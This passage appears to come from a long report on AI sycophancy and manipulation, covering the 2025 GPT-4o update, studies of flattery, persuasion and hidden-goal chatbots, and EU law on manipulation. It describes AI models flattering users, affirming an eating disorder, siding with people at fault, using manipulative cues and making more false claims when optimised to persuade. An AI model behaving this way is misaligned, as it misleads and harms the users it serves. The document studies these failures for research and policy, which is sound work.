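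*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts one of the worst replies, which Bloomberg reported. A user pretending to have an eating disorder wrote about embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT gave several, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, quotes the model telling someone "You are divine and chosen", though nobody can judge that line properly without the rest of the conversation.

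### How a modest change could tip the balance

OpenAI did not disclose how much weight it gave each reward signal. Invented numbers can show why the weights matter. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the signal based on thumbs scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total reward that comes from thumbs, then:

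honest reply = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w

flattering reply = 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w

The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds one third. At 30%, the honest reply scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. At 40%, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, even though neither signal's scores have changed. The threshold would differ between requests, so a real model would change more gradually. Still, several changes that each look harmless could together move many requests past their thresholds.

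This account of the cause is plausible but unproven. OpenAI changed several things at once and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, OpenAI would have to retrain the same model without it and compare the two versions.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Researchers had warned about this incentive well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more positive feedback on a poem or argument when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3, one of the five, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

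Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters had encouraged this, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then measured how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Agreement was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

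In a second test, they collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed each one with replies that corrected it. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

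Those endorsements were unusually persuasive because Sharma and colleagues had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The human raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show how convincing a false answer can be, but provide little evidence of how much people enjoy hearing that they are right.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) defines sycophancy as agreeing when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. In three datasets of human preferences, the researchers calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

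| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it is reasonable because the user was right. The last row is more troubling because Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Of the three groups, these voters are the closest to people clicking a thumbs up, since only they were ordinary users judging replies to their own messages. The raters for HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had studied, were paid to imagine themselves as the user, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of differing values. The three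 groups saw different conversations, which may explain part of the difference in their preferences.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on many correct claims, where agreement is deserved, may learn that agreement in general earns reward. The reward model in the tampering experiment similarly learned to reward a keyword that merely accompanied good answers.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

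Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Excluding replies that took no clear position, the models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts.

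One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, in a reply quoted by The Decoder, called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. This reply came from an earlier version of GPT-4o, so the April update exaggerated a tendency the model already had.

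Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The table gives the effect of endorsement, compared with criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

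| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

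These effects are probably larger than a switch from a flattering model to a balanced one would produce. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the article, the critical chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the story. Some participants may have behaved well in the conflict they described. The researchers did not include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Even so, the critical chatbot's quality ratings were only slightly lower. Many people seem willing to hear that they were wrong, which should encourage developers who fear that honesty will drive users away.

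### Sycophancy in 2026

In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic classifier checked about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked what they should do. It found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18% against 9%).

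Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that included this kind of pressure. For each one, Claude produced two replies, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles. In a later test, the resulting model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued real conversations in which an earlier model had been sycophantic. When the topic was relationships, it was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

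Anthropic found those conversations among those that users had shared through its thumbs up and thumbs down buttons. It used this feedback to find failures and a different judge to supply the reward. Anthropic cautions that it changed other things between the two models, so the new training may not account for all of the improvement. The grader was also a Claude model, so it could share some of the faults it was checking for.

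OpenAI's models seem to have improved too. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on a site that collects test results, lists GPT-4o at 14.5 and the main GPT-5 model at 5.2, where lower is better. But Gubailovsky (2026), in a Russian article on flattery by AI models, describes a broader survey in which Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half had faded, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had grown worse, including agreeing with the user.

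These results may not conflict, because a company can reduce sycophancy in the situations it tests while new features increase it elsewhere. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about seven percentage points across 14 models. It also rose after other conversation containing personal details, even when the details were about someone else. Long analytical text slightly lowered it. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

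### Approval now and approval on reflection

For a request like the one about the business plan, the artificial-price test may have no gold label. A developer could instead compare users' first reactions with those users' later or better-informed opinions, without having to decide what good advice is. If users approve of an answer at once but would reject it on reflection, their first approval is too high by their own standards.

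The April incident is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Users in the trial liked the model, and many people complained after the release, but these may have been different people. OpenAI would have had to ask the same users twice to learn whether individuals changed their minds.

The simplest way is to ask again later, as suggested earlier for career advice, perhaps once the user has launched the business or spoken to the estranged sister. After the incident, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, and Anthropic has suggested interviewing people some time after they receive guidance. Bad luck can distort these later ratings. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues also suggest that flattery can distort them more deeply. If a flattering answer makes a man surer that he was right to shout at his sister, he may rate it just as highly a month later. Long-term satisfaction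 would then count the answer as a success, even though it had influenced the man as well as his rating.

An informed rating avoids some of this by giving the user a relevant fact before asking them to rate the reply again. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister and the model takes the user's side. The developer could then show the user how the same model replies when the sister tells the story. If it takes her side just as warmly, the user learns that its support meant very little.

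Almost anyone might mark a chatbot down after such a demonstration, so the developer needs a comparison group. Imagine that 2,000 users try the earlier model and 2,000 try the updated one, and that both groups see the reply to the other side. These figures are invented:

| Model | Approve at once | Approve after seeing the other reply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
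| Updated version | 80% | 58% | −22 points |

The update scores 10 points better than the earlier version among uninformed users but 8 points worse among informed users, a difference far too large to be chance with groups of this size. The earlier version's 4-point fall indicates roughly how much the demonstration alone puts people off. The update fell 22 points, and the remaining 18 are a reasonable estimate of how much of its approval depended on users not knowing how it treats everyone else.

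Cheng and colleagues could have measured this with little extra effort. At the end of the live experiment, after collecting the ratings, they told participants whether the chatbot had been set up to agree or disagree with them. They could then have asked for the ratings again. The preprint suggests that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, as happens when someone discovers that a friend's praise was insincere.

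Reflective approval has limits as a standard. A grieving person may need reassurance and later feel embarrassed by it, and the later view isn't obviously the correct one. Informed ratings also depend on which facts the developer shows users, and that choice could be slanted. The method is most convincing when the fact bears directly on what the user wanted. For example, someone who asked for an impartial opinion would surely want to know that the model agrees with both sides.

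### An effect that nobody wanted

A prosecutor would struggle to prove specific intent here. OpenAI wrote that the effects "were not intended", and its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. Nothing in its accounts suggests that anyone wanted to mislead users, and it withdrew the model within days, which is consistent with the effects being unintended.

Recklessness is a closer question. The company knew that sycophancy was a risk, rewarded the model for users' approval, had no release test for the problem, and released the update after some of its own experts had expressed unease. Sharma and colleagues had published their findings about 18 months earlier. In the company's defence, the experts' warning was vague and the company's other evidence was favourable. The release looks more like carelessness than a decision to ignore a known danger, although a developer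 who repeated the mistake today would have a much weaker excuse. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response to Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences, and if that is right, developers will find it harder each year to claim they did not foresee it.

The but-for test can at least separate flattery from a genuinely favourable opinion. When an assistant gives the same poem warmer feedback because the user claims to have written it, the extra praise does not reflect the poem's quality.

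The test for deception gives mixed results. The affirmations about hunger make no factual claim, and the user had asked for them, so the test would miss one of the most dangerous replies in the incident. A verdict on a quarrel is different because it implies that the model has weighed the case. Participants in the experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and other participants described the critical chatbot that way about as often. If a model would side with whoever tells the story, the impression of fairness is false even when each sentence is only an opinion.

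### Manipulation, error or warmth

The complaint on OpenAI's forum called the flattery "manipulation", and some definitions support this. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes sycophantic models as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without improving. Noggle's newer account requires an induced mistake but no particular motive, so a reply that persuades someone at fault that they have nothing to apologise for could count. Such a reply would often be covert too, since people who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion don't know what is influencing them. Knowing that an AI wrote the reply does not seem to protect them. In the second experiment, participants thought less of a reply when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

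Others would call the update a training error, because OpenAI misjudged a set of reward signals and got a result it disliked. That is probably how the behaviour arose, and it matters for blame. But behaviour that nobody intended can still harm users. A hospital needs a way to detect when a badly calibrated medical device is poisoning a patient, even though nobody meant it to.

The best defence of agreeable models is that people are entitled to want kindness, and that a company is being paternalistic if it overrides their ratings to serve what it says are their deeper wishes. This argument has some merit. A nervous beginner who shares a first poem may reasonably want encouragement more than a review, and a user who openly asks for a pep talk knows what they are getting.

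But the experiments suggest that a reply can be kind without endorsing what the user did. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in the tone of a close friend and others in a neutral, machine-like tone. The tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends, but whether the reply sided with them made a large difference. A model can therefore sympathise with someone who has quarrelled with their sister and still tell them that they owe her an apology.

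Developers can also overcorrect for sycophancy. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that only counts agreement would score such replies as an improvement, even when the user's plan was sound.

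## Experiments that try to measure manipulation separately from persuasion

A chatbot can change someone's mind by giving good reasons or by getting around their judgment, and the size of the change does not show which it did. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both how often an AI model used manipulative tactics and how far people's beliefs and choices shifted. Where they could compare the two, a large increase in manipulative tactics brought almost no increase in how far people shifted.

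### Eight cues and 10,101 participants

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, define persuasion as influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this view, an attempt to manipulate does "process harm" even if it fails. "Outcome harm" occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A seller who invents a rival buyer to rush a customer has done process harm even if the customer walks away.

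To measure the process, an AI grader searched the model's replies for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, by exaggerating or inventing dangers
- vilifying or unfairly blaming another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The list includes neither flattery nor one-sided evidence, so it would miss much of what went wrong with the GPT-4o update.

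Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. Two groups talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for police use of facial recognition. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative cues with one group, and not to deceive anyone or invent information with the other. The third group read cards with arguments for one side instead of talking to an AI. Because all three groups got one-sided material, comparing them shows what the conversation and the cues added.

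Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then act on that opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

### More cues, similar choices

The table shows the public policy results, with the last three rows calculated from the study's counts. People "changed sides" if they first opposed the position they were shown and later agreed with it.

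| Public policy | AI told to use cues | AI with hidden goal only | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replies containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Opponents who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The rate of cues more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but people changed sides, signed and donated at almost the same rates. Both AI groups changed sides and signed more often than the group with cards, though the difference in donations could be due to chance. In this subject, talking with the model had a much larger effect than the extra cues.

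The finance results were similar. Participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and 65% of those who initially favoured the other fund switched when the model was instructed to use cues, compared with 62% without those instructions and 35% with cards. The instructions did make a difference in health, where participants chose between two invented supplements. There, 55% switched with the instructions, compared with 41% without them and 46% with the cards. Nobody knows whether cues caused that difference, because the researchers had checked their AI grader only on policy conversations and counted cues only there.

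Individual cues also had mixed associations with the outcomes. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model vilified a group or cast doubt on people and institutions. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so this does not prove that frightening people backfires.

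Results from one country did not carry over reliably to another. Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to take action in health and policy, but their existing beliefs strengthened less.

The same model would therefore score differently on a process test and an outcome test. The US spoofing statute is a process test because it applies even if nobody reacts to the order, while the artificial-price test is an outcome test. A developer who used only a process test would have rated the policy model much safer without the instructions, even though it changed nearly as many minds.

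### Why persuasive models made more false claims

If the cues did little, something else must have persuaded people. The best evidence about what that was comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. The researchers had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues, then used AI models to check 466,769 of the claims the 19 models had made. Professional fact-checkers' ratings of a sample agreed well with the AI ratings.

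The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Offering plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the user's mind most. This resembles RLHF, with belief change rewarded instead of approval, except that the reward model only selected replies and did not retrain the chatbot. In two open-source models, the method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The smaller model became about as persuasive as a version of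 GPT-4o.

Other changes reduced accuracy more. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Multiplying these figures gives about 15.5 accurate and 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 4.7 and 0.9. The AI therefore made over three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

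False claims are useful evidence in a deception test because anyone with the right sources can identify them without knowing what the model intended. A developer who trains a model to change minds should expect more false claims and check for them.

But the result does not show that all persuasion deceives, or even that the false claims caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims accurate. After they controlled for the total number of claims a model made, the number of inaccurate ones did not predict how persuasive it was. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive either, but this is only limited evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 points. Another training method, in which models imitated successful conversations, made claims 4.9 points more accurate without significantly changing persuasion.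 Perhaps a model pressed for more and more facts runs out of true ones. Some false claims may also have been honest errors, which Ward and colleagues' definition of deception would exclude.

People seem poor at noticing false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the share of claims that were false had almost no relationship with listeners' sense that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and its advantage seems to have come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

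Two studies of conspiracy theories show that evidence can be used honestly or misleadingly. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, and its effect fell sharply only when it was told to argue without evidence. Telling people in advance that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, so its influence did not depend on hiding its aim. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested an AI that promoted conspiracy theories instead. Instructing it to use only accurate information made it less persuasive, but it still convinced some people by presenting accurate information misleadingly, as someone might discourage a person from flying by describing real plane crashes. Counting false claims would not detect this kind of influence because the individual claims are true.

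### Do warnings help?

If some influence depends on people not knowing what a chatbot is trying to do, telling them should weaken it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this with 1,500 UK adults and a chatbot that argued for a policy while hiding its aim. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the policy. Those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI moved about as far (13.1 points), probably because almost everyone already knew this. A third group, also shown the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions, moved 6.3 points.

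The jury in Phillips's case was told that a fully disclosed transaction is not manipulative. By that standard, the 6.3 points that remained look like ordinary persuasion, and the half that disappeared depended on concealment. The division is not exact, because the notice told people that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal, which might make them reject even its good arguments. This may be why the notice had an effect when the simpler announcement in *Just the Facts* did not, though the two studies also covered different subjects.

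General warnings have done less well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it, but left them about as sure that they were right and no more willing to make amends.

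*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 readers chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that promoted those books, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of its users noticed any bias. Adding "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book to 55.5%, a difference that could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to hide its promotion made users less likely to notice it, but also less likely to choose a sponsored book (40.7%).

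The most detailed warnings had the largest effect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface called DISARM that flags manipulative replies. A user can open a flagged reply to see the suspect phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it may influence them, and the hidden incentive it may serve. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that aim without flags and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction.

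People who saw the flags also thought the chatbot was less ethical and less reliable. They were less inclined to act on its advice, though this effect was smaller than the effect on their trust. About 40% of their messages offered no resistance, and when they did object, it was usually to what the chatbot had said and seldom to its motives.

The flags clearly helped people resist this chatbot. It is less clear whether they helped people judge advice, because everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, and someone who rejected everything a flagged chatbot said would have done very well. To separate better judgment from general suspicion, the researchers would have needed another group who received honest advice, with a few mistaken flags.

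### Who decides what counts as manipulative?

The DISARM interface took its flags from the plan the chatbot made before writing each reply, so it did not have to detect tactics in the text. A real product would have only the text. When Smith and colleagues tried labelling replies from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier scored no higher than 0.11 against them, so they abandoned that approach.

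Akbulut and colleagues had a similar problem with their AI grader. It matched experts' labels 94.8% of the time on clear examples but matched people's labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set. On a small sample from the harder set, experts agreed with the grader slightly more than chance would predict (0.15), and they agreed with laypeople no more than chance would predict (−0.05).

The researchers had filled the harder set with borderline replies, so the 43% figure doesn't mean the grader was wrong that often in the main study. When they ran the grader on simulated conversations in which the model's only task was to help the user decide, it flagged just 1.9% of replies. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is therefore probably real, although the exact figures depend on who decides which replies to flag.

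Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Suppose a model tells a 60-year-old that her savings could run out by the time she is 75. Under the study's definition, this is an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates the danger, and a grader cannot tell whether it does without knowing her bank balance and spending. Training graders to get better at spotting emotional language would not settle such a case.

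Models evidently behave differently with simulated users than with real people. In simulated policy conversations, the grader found cues in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to use them and 22.3% when it was not, more than double the rates with real participants. This is a reason for caution about any test that relies on simulated users, including the one by Williams and colleagues.

### Small stakes and short conversations

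Experimenters cannot ethically cause serious harm, so they use small stakes. Participants in the Google DeepMind study could give up at most a bonus of a few dollars, for fictitious charities, investments and supplements. The study's effects fall well short of the "significant harm" that EU law requires. Participants in the e-book experiment had a real choice between the book and $1, and roughly a third kept the book.

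Changes in people's opinions are also a poor guide to what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured AI's effects on real actions, such as signing petitions and giving money to charity, and found no correlation with its effects on attitudes. A developer who measures only attitudes could therefore misjudge which models change behaviour.

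The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues, who had tested AI against debaters, contacted participants again, typically ten months later, and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These studies could overstate the danger, because paid participants sit through long political conversations that most people would leave. They could also understate it, because someone who is desperate about a debt and has confided in the same chatbot for months may be much easier to exploit than a stranger earning a few pounds for a survey.

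### From users to raters

Results about users do not necessarily apply to raters. Participants in these experiments say what they think about a policy, while raters judge whether an answer is good. Raters may also have written guidelines and time to look things up, and they usually have no personal interest in the question. These differences could protect them from manipulation.

Some of the evidence suggests that the protection is limited. In the experiments with debaters, participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Raters are asked to report something close to that feeling, so an answer packed with claims might win their approval too. Wen and colleagues' raters, who had only a few minutes to judge each answer, approved more wrong answers when the invented evidence became more convincing. However, no one in the persuasion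 studies was asked to check a claim, and a rater who has to do so might notice more errors.

In the study of sycophancy warnings, a stronger version of the banner, which also mentioned harm to relationships, lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's answers but left the chatbot's influence on them almost unchanged. If a developer showed raters a similar warning, their scores might fall without becoming more accurate.

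A developer could test this using gold labels. Suppose that without flags, raters approve 80 of 100 correct answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones. These two outcomes are invented:

| With flags | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Raters become more suspicious | 60 | 30 |
| Raters become better judges | 78 | 30 |

In both cases the flags prevent 20 wrong answers from being approved. In the first case they also prevent 20 correct answers from being approved, so a model trained on those ratings would lose reward on correct answers as often as on wrong ones. The test should include some mistaken flags, because any detector that works from text alone will sometimes flag an honest answer.

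## European rules that look at effects and do not always require intent

The persuasion experiments could measure how far a chatbot shifted people's choices, but not its intent. Two EU laws fit this kind of evidence better than the American rules do, because authorities can apply them without proving that anyone meant to mislead. The Market Abuse Regulation covers trading, and the AI Act covers AI systems, including those that learn from human feedback to manipulate people.

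### Market manipulation without proof of intent

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024) defines manipulation mainly by its effect on a market. Its first rule covers any trade, order or other behaviour that gives false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of a financial instrument, or that secures its price at an "abnormal or artificial level". In both cases a likely effect is enough, and neither part of the rule mentions the trader's state of mind.

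A trader can escape this first rule by showing both that the conduct had legitimate reasons and that it conformed with an accepted market practice. A practice counts as accepted only if a national authority has approved it for that particular market, after considering such things as its transparency and whether it improves liquidity. The defence does not extend to a separate ban on trading that uses a "fictitious device" or other deception.

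Article 12 would not have helped the CFTC much against DRW, since it gives no method for recognising an artificial price. But if an authority found that the price was artificial, it would not have to prove that DRW intended this, and DRW would have to justify its bids. The convexity argument might count as a legitimate reason, but DRW would also need an approved practice that covered bidding in the settlement window.

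The Michigan trading program would probably be an easier case. Article 12 separately covers behaviour that "manipulates the calculation of a benchmark", and that phrase does not require knowledge. A firm could not easily defend itself by saying its program had found the strategy on its own.

Under another part of the article, spreading misleading information counts as manipulation only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was misleading. The article also covers people who voice an opinion about a share they already hold and profit from its effect on the price without properly disclosing their interest, even if the opinion is sincere and correct. A similar rule for chatbots would cover a chatbot that recommended a good book without disclosing that the publisher had paid for the recommendation.

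### When manipulation becomes a crime

The European Union's *Directive 2014/57/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires most member states to make market manipulation a crime, at least when it is serious and intentional. According to its preamble, sanctions under the Market Abuse Regulation require neither seriousness nor intent. A case can be serious because the profit or the damage to the market was large, or because the manipulator works in finance. Member states may also criminalise reckless or seriously negligent manipulation.

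The criminal definition also omits the words "likely to", as the text in Better Regulation's *Article 5 Market manipulation* (2014) shows. An order that was likely to mislead other traders but didn't could therefore lead to a fine under the regulation without meeting the directive's minimum definition of a crime.

The United Kingdom did not take part in the directive but makes a similar distinction. *Market abuse*, a guide by the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists manipulation as a civil offence under the UK version of the regulation. Criminal manipulation comes under a different statute. One of its offences, in *Financial Services Act 2012, Section 90* (2012), is creating a false or misleading impression of a market or price, but only if the person intended to create that impression.

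Purpose can still matter in a civil case. In July 2025 the UK's Upper Tribunal upheld industry bans on three Mizuho International traders who had placed large orders for Italian government bond futures while holding small orders on the opposite side. The summary of *Jorge Lopez Gonzalez, Poojan Sheth, Diego Urra v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) lists among the issues whether the large orders gave a false signal and whether they belonged to an abusive scheme or a legitimate strategy. The FCA says the traders did not intend to execute the large orders, and reports fines of £223,400, £100,000 and £57,600.

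The tribunal probably could not have avoided the question of intent. A large order misleads the market only if the trader doesn't want it to trade, so an authority that need not prove intent as a separate element may still need evidence of it to show that the order sent a false signal. Showing that an AI answer is false sometimes requires no evidence of intent, because anyone can check whether a cited study exists.

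### Which techniques the AI Act covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which an authority must establish:

- Someone has placed the system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
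- The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, as when a video flashes an image too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice in other ways, typically by exploiting a bias or weakness. One example in the guidelines is a system that uses someone's personal data to write messages that person will find hard to resist. People may be unable to resist such a system even when they know it is trying to influence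 them, so the ban does not require the influence to be hidden.

The European Commission considers that the ban can apply even if no human wanted the system to manipulate anyone, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. It gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because RLHF "can be 'gamed'" through them. The guidelines cite the paper by Ward and colleagues as a source on deception that a system learns in training.

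Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company took suitable precautions against significant harm. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts may not count as deceptive if the company warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. The guidelines' reading makes sense for systems that learn their own behaviour, but it is not binding. A company could argue in court that "purposefully" has its ordinary meaning, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

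### Distorted decisions and significant harm

The AI Act requires a comparison like the but-for test in Phillips's trial, but applies it to the person the technique was used on. That person must have decided differently because of the technique. An experiment with a control group can estimate how often this happens. In the Google DeepMind study, the instructions to manipulate changed the supplement choices of about 14 in every 100 people, though nobody was harmed.

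An authority can act without waiting for such results. The European Commission borrows from EU consumer law, which requires only that a practice be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts that decision. This could cover the answer that described two favourable trials and left out the other eight.

An average can also hide the problem, as it did when a chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in only 2% of its users. The guidelines therefore let authorities consider particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Gullibility and loneliness are not on that list, but exploiting them may still breach Article 5(1)(a).

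The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises would not normally qualify. The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water. If some users are likely to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, the ban applies even though the company only meant to promote healthy living. By contrast, the guidelines would allow a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and the benefits outweigh it.

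Under the guidelines, it also matters whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A company that had seen its chatbot tell drug users to relapse would be in a much worse position than one whose careful tests had found no problem.

### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the European Commission describes as transparent influence that respects a person's ability to choose. Such persuasion can appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it should give accurate information and explain what the system is trying to do. Consent can make a difference, so a language course may use subliminal techniques if learners know about them and freely agree.

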